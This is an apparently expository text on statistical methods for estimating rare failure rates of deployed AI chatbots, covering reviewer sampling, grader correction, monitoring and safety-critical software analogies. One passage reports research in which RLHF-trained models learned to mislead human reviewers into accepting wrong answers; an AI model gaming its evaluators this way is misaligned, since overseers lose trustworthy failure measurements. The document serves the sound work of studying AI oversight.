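If reviewers find 100 failures in 10,000 sampled conversations, the estimated failure rate is 1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 1.2%. The precision depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the amount of traffic, so 10,000 reviews give about the same precision for a billion conversations as for a million.

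Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes far more reviews than estimating the rate of a common one. The relative precision depends on how many failures are in the sample, and 100 failures give a standard error of about 10% of the rate. If one conversation in a million fails, finding 100 failures takes about 100 million reviews. At one minute per review, that would take one person about 830 years of full-time work.

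### Reviewing flagged conversations more often

Nearly all of those reviews would go to conversations in which nothing went wrong. A developer can instead let a cheap classifier flag suspicious conversations, and have people read a larger share of the flagged group than of the rest. This is stratified review. The raw share of failures in such a sample is far too high, so each result gets a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection:

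$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations, $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that conversation $i$ is picked for review. A conversation with a 1 in 200 chance of being picked stands for 200 conversations. The estimate is right on average as long as every conversation has some chance of review, however bad the classifier is.

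Suppose a service has a billion conversations, a classifier flags a million of them, and reviewers read 5,000 from each group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight of each review | 200 | 199,800 |
| Failures found | 50 | 0 |
| Estimated failures in the group | 10,000 | 0 |
| 95% confidence | about 7,400 to 13,200 | up to about 600,000 |

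The upper limit of 600,000 failures comes from the rule that when a sample of $n$ contains no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Almost all the uncertainty is therefore about conversations that the classifier passed. Reading all one million flagged conversations would establish how many of them are failures but would not reduce that uncertainty. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures to lower the limit for that group to 10,000.

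A uniform sample of 10,000 would have contained about ten flagged conversations. If all the failures were in the flagged group, the sample would have had a 90% chance of containing none of them. The upper limit for the whole service would then have been 300,000 failures, which is lower than the limit from stratified review, but the developer would have had no evidence of the 10,000 failures that stratified review found.

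The estimate is also fragile. One failure among the 5,000 unflagged reviews would have raised the estimated total from 10,000 to about 210,000.

The developer can divide the reviews using Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934 that minimises the variance of the estimate by giving each group reviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Even if only one unflagged conversation in ten million is a failure, the unflagged group is so large that it gets about three quarters of the reviews. In practice the developer doesn't know this failure rate and has to guess it, often from the classifier's scores.

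Improving the classifier can't replace human review of the cases it doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in a US food-assistance programme, where some errors leave no trace an AI system could detect. When the system flagged only 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when they added ordinary review of other cases. With perfect flagging of detectable errors, those numbers rose only to 21 and 27.

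### How a grader's errors distort the measured rate

A grader, a model that labels outputs automatically, can read all billion conversations. It makes two kinds of error. Let $d$ be the share of real failures that it marks as failures and $a$ the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly marks as failures. The share of all outputs that it marks is then, on average,

$$s = d\,\theta + a\,(1-\theta)$$

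Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With this grader, a model's measured accuracy is 60% when its true accuracy is 50%, and 84% when its true accuracy is 90%. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true accuracy is 75%.

When failures are rare, false positives make up most of the measured failure rate. Suppose that one conversation in ten million is a failure, and that the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly marks one acceptable conversation in ten thousand. In a billion conversations, it marks 90 of the 100 real failures and about 100,000 acceptable conversations, so the measured rate is about a thousand times the true rate. If an update to the grader raised its false-positive rate from 1.0 to 1.1 in ten thousand, the measured rate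 would rise by a hundred times the true failure rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point about rare mental health emergencies, and compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

If the developer knows both error rates, solving the equation for $\theta$ removes the bias:

$$\theta = \frac{s-a}{d-a}$$

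This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, and it has the same form as the correction that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues apply to an OOD detector. In practice the developer estimates $d$ and $a$ by having people label some outputs that the grader has also labelled. If people have labelled $m_1$ real failures and $m_0$ acceptable outputs, the variance of the corrected estimate is roughly

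$$\frac{1}{(d-a)^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{d(1-d)}{m_1}\right]$$

Grading more conversations shrinks only the first term. In the example, the middle term is the obstacle, because the developer has to subtract a false-positive rate a thousand times larger than the failure rate it wants to estimate. Reducing the standard error to one in ten million would take about 12 billion human labels on acceptable outputs, compared with ten million labels for human review without a grader.

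Lee and colleagues work out when using human labels to correct a grader is better than using the same labels for direct review. If the grader is right 90% of the time on both failures and successes, correction is better for failure rates between 17% and 83%. If it is right 99% of the time on both, the range widens to about 1% to 99%. When failures are rare, a grader that catches 90% of them helps only if it makes fewer than about 0.7 false positives per real failure. None of the seven graders they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the general condition for correction to be better, though one did on an easier benchmark.

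A grader that fails this test can still narrow down which conversations people read, but the developer would also have to sample the unmarked ones to estimate how many failures it missed.

**Reusing old error rates.** Lee and colleagues show that measured values of $d$ and $a$ remain valid when the failure rate changes, as long as the grader treats each kind of output as before. That condition can fail when the developer replaces the model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the difference $d-a$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. For the same grader on biology questions, the difference was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. The correction multiplies any mismatch in the assumed error rates by $1/(d-a)$. In the biology test, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models picked the wrong model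 as more accurate, with apparent confidence. A developer comparing the failure rates of a new release and the last one therefore needs fresh human labels for each.

### Grading everything, then correcting with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the two error rates separately. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the grader marks conversation $i$ as a failure and 0 otherwise. The true label is the grader's label plus the grader's error, $y_i = g_i + (y_i-g_i)$, and averages add up in the same way:

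$$\theta = \text{average of } g + \text{average of } (y-g)$$

The developer finds the first average by grading all $N$ conversations, and estimates the second from a uniform random sample of $n$ that people also label:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-g_j)$$

This is right on average for any grader, even one that guesses, because the second term measures whatever bias the first one has.

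Suppose the grader marks 6.0% of a million conversations as failures. In a sample of 1,000, people find 52 failures (5.2%) and the grader marks 66 (6.6%). The correction is therefore −1.4 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 4.6%. This is more credible than the 5.2% from the human labels alone, because the grader marked a higher share of the sample than of all the conversations, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many bad ones.

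The gain in precision depends on how often the grader and the human reviewers disagree. If they disagree on 20 of the 1,000 conversations, the standard error is about 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for the human labels alone. Reaching 0.45 points with human labels alone would take about 2,500 reviews.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{all}} - \bar g_{\text{sample}})$$

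With $\lambda=0$ the estimate doesn't use the grader's labels, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the formula above. The best $\lambda$ is close to the covariance of the human and grader labels divided by the variance of the grader's labels. In the example it is about 0.74, which gives an estimate of 4.8% with a standard error of 0.40 percentage points.

A grader that is no better than the model it grades can save at most half of the labels, according to a 2025 theorem by Dorner and colleagues cited in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026). This limit is a problem for a developer whose deployed model is also its most capable one. The saving nearly disappears when failures are rare. With one failure in ten million and one false positive in ten thousand, the best weight is about 0.001 and the grader saves fewer than one human label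 in a thousand.

Old labels can bias the prediction-powered estimate in a way they don't bias the Rogan–Gladen correction. With Lee and colleagues' grader, if the model was right 75% of the time when the human labels were collected and is right 50% of the time now, the prediction-powered estimate of its current accuracy is 60%. This method therefore needs labels from the same traffic as the grades.

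### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang and colleagues use this estimator in the running-risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each time step, the monitor receives a few human-labelled inputs and a larger unlabelled batch, and computes a prediction-powered estimate of the current risk. It then averages these estimates and applies the original test's alarm rule. The limit on false alarms holds for any grader, as long as the monitor sets the grader's weight using only earlier steps. Otherwise, the weight could depend on the errors it is supposed to average out.

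In their language-model experiment, the researchers monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step, it answered one question with a human label and 15 without. A second model answered the same questions, and the monitor counted a provisional error wherever the two answers differed. From step 200, the researchers gave it harder questions, chosen because a larger model had got them wrong. The true running risk crossed the permitted level at step 280.

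| | Human labels only | With the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarm | about step 530 | about step 500 |
| Delay after the limit was crossed | about 250 steps | about 220 steps |
| Human labels used by then | about 530 | about 500 |
| Unlabelled questions used by then | none | about 7,500 |

Using 7,500 automatic labels therefore reduced the number of human labels needed by about 30. Better graders led to earlier alarms. With adaptive weights, the average alarm came at step 509 when a 3-billion-parameter model supplied the provisional labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. In trials without a harmful shift, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target throughout. In an image experiment, the alarm came at about step 760 with the grader and 800 without it. A monitor that used no labels never raised the alarm.

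The gain is modest partly because a corrected estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1. At full weight, its possible range is three times as wide as that of an ordinary failure rate, and the confidence sequence has to allow for the extremes. This limits the gain most when failures are rare. For a rare failure whose rate is twice the alarm limit, Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula predicts that even a perfect grader with 15 free labels for every human one would shorten the delay by only about a third at full weight.

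The method also inherits the running average's slow response after a long good record.

### When to buy labels

Zhang and colleagues collect labels at a constant rate. An earlier method, request-and-reverify, collects them only when a detector reports a change in the inputs. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) prove in *MLDEMON* that in the worst case this method's monitoring error doesn't shrink, however slowly the data drift. After the change of law in the customs example, the detector would report no change, so the office would never collect the labels that reveal the errors.

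MLDEMON labels inputs at a minimum rate and switches to a higher rate when they look unusual. It sets the rate by ranking the latest anomaly score among all past scores. The tolerated error determines the minimum rate, and the budget determines the maximum. Ginart and colleagues tested it on eight data streams, including incoming email for a spam filter and images for a face-recognition system whose users began to wear masks. When labels were scarce, it estimated accuracy with about 20% less error than request-and-reverify for the same number of labels. It had the best trade-off between labels and error in 19 of 24 comparisons. Request-and-reverify sometimes did slightly better when the anomaly scores were informative.

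The theory assumes that the data change gradually, by at most a fixed amount per input, and that an expert immediately supplies a perfect label. Even under these assumptions, the labelling rate needed to guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels.

Zhou and colleagues address a narrower decision that developers face constantly: whether an update made a model better, worse or neither, within a tolerance. Both versions answer the same pool of prompts. The outcome $Y$ for a prompt is 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. A grader predicts each outcome, and the method, called SOLD, chooses one prompt at a time for a person to label. Each label contributes

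$$Z = \mu + \frac{Y-m}{r}$$

where $m$ is the prediction for that prompt, $\mu$ is the average prediction over the pool, and $r$ is the prompt's chance of selection relative to uniform sampling. The formula joins prediction-powered correction to inverse weighting. SOLD then bets on these values and stops when the wealth is large enough, which limits the probability of a wrong decision whenever labelling stops.

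Neyman allocation, the obvious way to choose prompts, concentrates on those where the grader is unsure, but it can force the bettor to make small bets. Suppose that for half the prompts the grader gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right, and that for the other half its prediction is very uncertain. Neyman allocation labels the confident half about a sixth as often as the other half, so each label from the confident half carries a heavy weight. If the grader were as wrong as possible about one of those prompts, $Z$ would be about −6.2, compared with −1.5 under uniform sampling. The bettor must never risk wealth falling below zero, so with a tolerance of five points the largest safe bet falls from 0.65 to 0.16. Wealth then grows slowly even if no such error ever occurs. SOLD avoids this by labelling each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the outcome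 could fall below the prediction.

| Labels needed relative to SOLD | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, with the grader's correction | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Neyman allocation, with the grader's correction | 6.49 | 9.47 |
| Uniform sampling, no grader | 2.45 | 5.41 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the grader on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. In the hardest simulated case, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels with a 93.3% accurate grader and 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one, while SOLD needed 518 with the more accurate grader. Uniform sampling with the grader's correction came within 16% to 36% of SOLD on average, so most of the benefit comes from the correction.

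These tests used a fixed pool of prompts and tolerances of two to ten percentage points, conditions very different from looking for rare failures in a changing stream. But the problem with Neyman allocation also applies to stratified review. If the developer estimates the failure rate among unflagged conversations from the classifier's confident scores, Neyman allocation will assign too few reviewers to the group that could contain 600,000 missed failures.

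### When reviewers disagree

All these methods treat the human label as the truth, but for many safety failures, qualified people don't agree on the label. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect consistency, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rating factors, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI reports somewhat better results from its own clinicians, who agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

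The psychiatrists disagreed systematically. Their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews one put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Hiring more reviewers reduces random error, but here it would only change the mix of outlooks behind the average. A failure rate for such responses is meaningful only alongside the standard the reviewers applied.

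Annotators also disagree about other harms, to different degrees. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, annotators disagreed on 27% of 525 responses. Their average kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.31, although they agreed much more about physical harm. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found a kappa of 0.55 on prompts drawn from those a safety classifier had got wrong, which are harder than average. Language models disagree too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the same samples.

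When failures are rare, even a small rate of disagreement among reviewers can badly distort the estimate. To check an automatic grader, *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) had three people review 76 responses that the grader had called safe. One reviewer marked none of them as unsafe, another marked one, and the third marked three. Suppose reviewers in the billion-conversation example were far more consistent and wrongly marked only one acceptable conversation in a thousand as a failure. They would still mark about five of the 5,000 unflagged conversations they reviewed, and the weights would turn those five into a million false failures. Having other people recheck every apparent failure takes little work, because there are so few, and it removes careless errors, but it doesn't resolve disagreement about what counts as a failure.

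### Failures that reviewers miss

Rechecking apparent failures does not find the failures that reviewers accepted as correct. A developer can measure how often reviewers miss failures by planting known errors among the items for review. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so noticing a problem did not reliably lead to a better label.

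At a 44% catch rate, the 50 failures found among flagged conversations in the billion-conversation example would imply about 23,000 failures in that group instead of 10,000. The limit for the unflagged group would rise from 600,000 to about 1.4 million.

Training can make failures harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Reviewers had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems, while the model got no better at the tasks. A failure rate estimated from such reviews could fall because the model had become more persuasive.

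Prediction-powered estimation can't fix reviewers' mistakes, because it corrects the grader toward their labels. If the grader flags a subtle flaw in some code and the reviewer misses it, the formula treats the grader's verdict as a false positive and subtracts it.

Graders tend to miss certain kinds of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. Litvak had made all seven of the missed errors by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A chatbot answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction has the same kind of error, and nothing in its text looks wrong.

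Planted errors measure reviewers' catch rate only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. If reviewers can't recognise a kind of failure at all, their catch rate for it is zero, and reading more conversations doesn't lower the upper bound on how many such failures there are.

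## How small a failure rate live traffic can establish

The limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate after $n$ clean reviews, known as the "rule of three", follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ trials in a row are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

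$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, it rises to 4.7 with one failure in the sample and 6.3 with two.

If a service handles a billion conversations a week and reviewers find no failures in a random sample of 10,000, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures a week.

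| Clean reviews | Upper bound on the rate | Failures permitted per billion uses | One person's full-time work, at a minute per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 300,000 | 1 month |
| 520,000 (a year at 10,000 a week) | 5.8 per million | 5,800 | 4 years |
| 3 million | 1 per million | 1,000 | 25 years |
| 3 billion | 1 per billion | 1 | 25,000 years |

The last row amounts to reading every conversation for three weeks.

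### Checking after every trial

Continuous monitoring doesn't reduce the number of clean trials needed. To show that the failure rate is below $p$, a bettor can start with a wealth of 1 and stake all of it on each trial being clean. At fair odds, a clean trial multiplies the wealth by $1/(1-p)$ and a failure reduces it to zero. The average multiple is 1 if the true rate is exactly $p$, and less than 1 if the rate is higher. By Ville's inequality, a bettor facing a rate of $p$ or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. After $n$ clean trials the wealth is

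$$(1-p)^{-n} \approx e^{pn}$$

which reaches 20 when $n = \ln 20/p$, or about $3/p$. This is the same number that the rule of three gives.

No betting strategy can reduce the number of trials needed below a certain limit. A test that declares the rate to be below $p$ after $n$ clean trials will be wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$ when the rate is exactly $p$. Keeping that probability under 5% takes at least about $3/p$ trials.

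The bettor also loses everything at the first failure, even if that failure was bad luck. A model whose true failure rate is a tenth of $p$ has a 26% chance of failing at least once in $3/p$ trials. A bettor who stakes half their wealth on each trial can continue after a failure, but needs about $6/p$ clean trials, plus another $1.4/p$ for each failure.

Disproving a low rate is much quicker than establishing one. If the rate were one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in the first 10,000 reviews would be 1%, so a single failure among them is strong evidence that the rate is higher.

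### Life-critical software

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of arithmetic to software that people's lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the usual target as a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a similar target for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

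Butler and Finelli worked out how long engineers would have to test a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. With one copy running continuously, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

The testing time depends heavily on how many inputs the system handles. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. The slower system has far fewer chances to fail during a mission, so each input can carry a higher risk of failure, whereas a chatbot with a billion conversations a week has many chances to fail.

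**Reliability-growth models** predict the failure rate of a program's latest version by extrapolating how much the program has improved as programmers found and fixed faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as the number of removed bugs rose from one to six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. Even then, the testing would be infeasible, because finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs they examined, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

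Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In tests of a command-and-control system, reaching a mean time to failure of 289 seconds took 22 times that long, and reaching 1,054 seconds took 70 times that long. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

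A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier record puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating the program after each fix as a new program and counting only the failure-free time since then. By this standard, a developer who retrains a model after a failure must restart the count from zero.

**Redundant versions.** Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often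 highly reliable versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system. The same difficulty applies to a series of AI checks that all have to miss a dangerous conversation before it gets through.

**What a clean record predicts.** Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record implies for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

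$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The clean record therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. By the same formula, if a million reviewed conversations are all clean, the probability that the next billion are also all clean is 0.1%.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their main conclusion still valid 20 years later. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the results then depended more on whether the simulation and the automatic checking of answers could be trusted. The smallest failure rate that engineers can establish depends on the system and on what other evidence they have, and the paper rejects the common reading that the earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit.

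### Adding prior beliefs

Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much less driving is needed if an assessor already has good reason to think the car is safe.

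An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which gives a probability to every possible death rate before the test begins. When the test contains few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, then uses whichever prior is consistent with them and gives the least confidence in the claim.

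The assessor has to supply three numbers. One is an engineering goal $\epsilon$, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Another is the probability $\theta$ that the car already meets this goal. The third is the lowest death rate that is physically possible, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below $p$ is at least

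$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

This worst case assumes that a good car only just meets the goal and that a bad car is only just worse than the claim, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. Setting the confidence to 95% gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\bigl(19(1-\theta)/\theta\bigr)}{p-\epsilon}$$

If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the car needs 476 million miles, more than the 275 million given by the rule of three.

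The saving depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be safe, and on verification of a simple backup that can stop the car without machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini show that the prior can supply most of the conclusion. In one of their examples, 1,000 hours without a failure are enough to conclude that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours, but only because the observer gave it a 46% chance before the test. To use this method for a chatbot, a developer would need a comparable record from earlier chatbots, including how often confident safety claims about them proved wrong.

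A single failure can undo most of the benefit. In the self-driving example with $\theta=0.9$, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the least favourable prior, a good car now has the lowest possible death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one per $10^{15}$ miles, so one death is strong evidence that the car isn't good. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that under some prior beliefs, no amount of failure-free operation can make up for one failure.

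An assessment meant to be conservative can still be too optimistic. The least favourable prior depends on the claim, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it for a different claim can cause this error. Missing details can have the same effect. A log might record that a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a hazard. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* finds that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

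### Self-driving cars since 2016

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within about 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, because that precision requires observing nearly 100 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale.

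Commercial fleets have since grown much larger. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up from the end-of-March total of just over 220 million reported in Waymo (2026). At about 50 million miles a quarter, it would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates and percentages.

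| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 180 | about 1,020 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 | about 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 | about 58 |

These numbers are large enough to establish a big reduction in injuries. The 95% interval for the drop in injury crashes is about 79% to 85%, allowing only for chance in Waymo's count. The interval for serious crashes is wider because there were only three, but even its upper end of 8.8 crashes is 85% below the human figure. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The comparison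 covers only the cities where Waymo drives, none of which gets much snow, and it excludes freeways.

Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which its page lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have none about 15% of the time. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, and that is strong evidence that its fleet has a lower rate of these crashes there.

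For deaths, even the combined mileage is too small to show a difference from human drivers. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it could not yet detect a statistically significant difference. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, they would just miss the 95% standard. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be involved in at most one death over that distance about one time in five. The national rate is only a rough guide because it includes highways and rural roads.

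Serious crashes fell by 95%, so deaths have probably fallen too. This assumes the two are linked, and there have been too few deaths to confirm that they fell.

### How far back to count

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that RAND's calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. If either changes, the failure rate over the older miles may differ from the current one. A developer can count only recent data, which makes the sample smaller, or keep the old data and risk a misleading estimate.

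Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them by version would make differences harder to detect. Recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the technology's overall effect on safety, but it could hide a fault in the newest version. Waymo uses a separate process to approve each release.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence an old driving record provides after a move to a new city or a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim in the earlier example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. Beyond a certain point, more death-free miles on the old record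 increase the number of miles the new version needs, because an extremely good record makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

For gradual drift, the best length of record follows from a simple calculation. Suppose reviewers read $r$ conversations a week for $w$ weeks and find no failures, and the failure rate can rise by at most $d$ per week. The rule of three still bounds the average rate over the period, and the current rate can exceed that average by at most $dw/2$. The current rate is therefore at most

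$$\frac{3}{rw}+\frac{dw}{2}$$

The first term shrinks as the record gets longer and the second grows. The sum is smallest when $w=\sqrt{6/(rd)}$, where it equals $\sqrt{6d/r}$.

With 10,000 reviews a week and a possible rise of one in a million per week, the best period is about 24 weeks.

| Period counted | Bound if nothing drifts | Bound with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 300 per million | 300.5 per million |
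| 24 weeks | 12.5 per million | 24.5 per million |
| 52 weeks | 5.8 per million | 31.8 per million |

Reviewing 100 times as many conversations would lower the best bound only tenfold, to about 2.4 per million. The developer also has to know the limit $d$, and measuring a drift of one in a million per week would take far more reviews than this.

A sudden change violates any such limit. If a new jailbreak appeared on Monday, only the reviews since Monday count, and a week of 10,000 reviews without a failure gives a bound of 3 in 10,000 again. Reviewers would also be slow to notice the change. In the first section's example, the failure rate rises from about one to 11 in a million. At 10,000 reviews a week, reviewers would then find a failure about once every nine weeks. A developer who replaced the model every eight weeks, and counted only reviews of the current version, could never get the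 bound below about 37 in a million.

### When trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and a thousand near-identical inputs may provide little more evidence than one. Suppose 10,000 clean reviews come from 200 automated accounts that each send one request 50 times, and the model is either always right or always wrong on each account's request. The reviews then contain only 200 independent trials, so the bound is 1.5% instead of 0.03%.

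If reviewers draw conversations uniformly at random from the whole week's traffic, the sample gives a valid bound on that week's failure rate, even if the traffic was repetitive. The bound may not hold if they instead review whole sessions or a continuous stretch of the log, or if they use the result to predict another week's failure rate.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyse runs of tests in which one failure can make the next more likely. Let $p$ be the overall failure rate and $s$ the probability that a failure follows a failure. For the overall rate to stay constant, a success must lead to a failure with probability $p(1-s)/(1-p)$. When $p$ is small, the 95% upper bound after $n$ clean trials in a row is then about

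$$\frac{3}{n(1-s)}$$

If $s$ is 0.99, failures come in bursts that average 100. After 10,000 consecutive clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, a hundred times the usual figure, because the clean run is evidence about how often bursts begin.

A self-driving car has this problem because its software makes many decisions about the same few seconds of road. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* counts each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial, but warns that the trials' independence is "only approximate, at best". The problem also arises when one company's software supplies a tenth of a chatbot's traffic. A change to that company's standard prompt would alter 100 million conversations a week at once, and thousands of reviews that found no failures under the old prompt would provide little evidence of how the model handles the new one.

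## Forecasting unseen failures from near misses

The rule of three gives every clean review the same weight, even though some harmless responses come from prompts that often produce harmful ones. Running the model many times on the same prompt shows whether it is one of those prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

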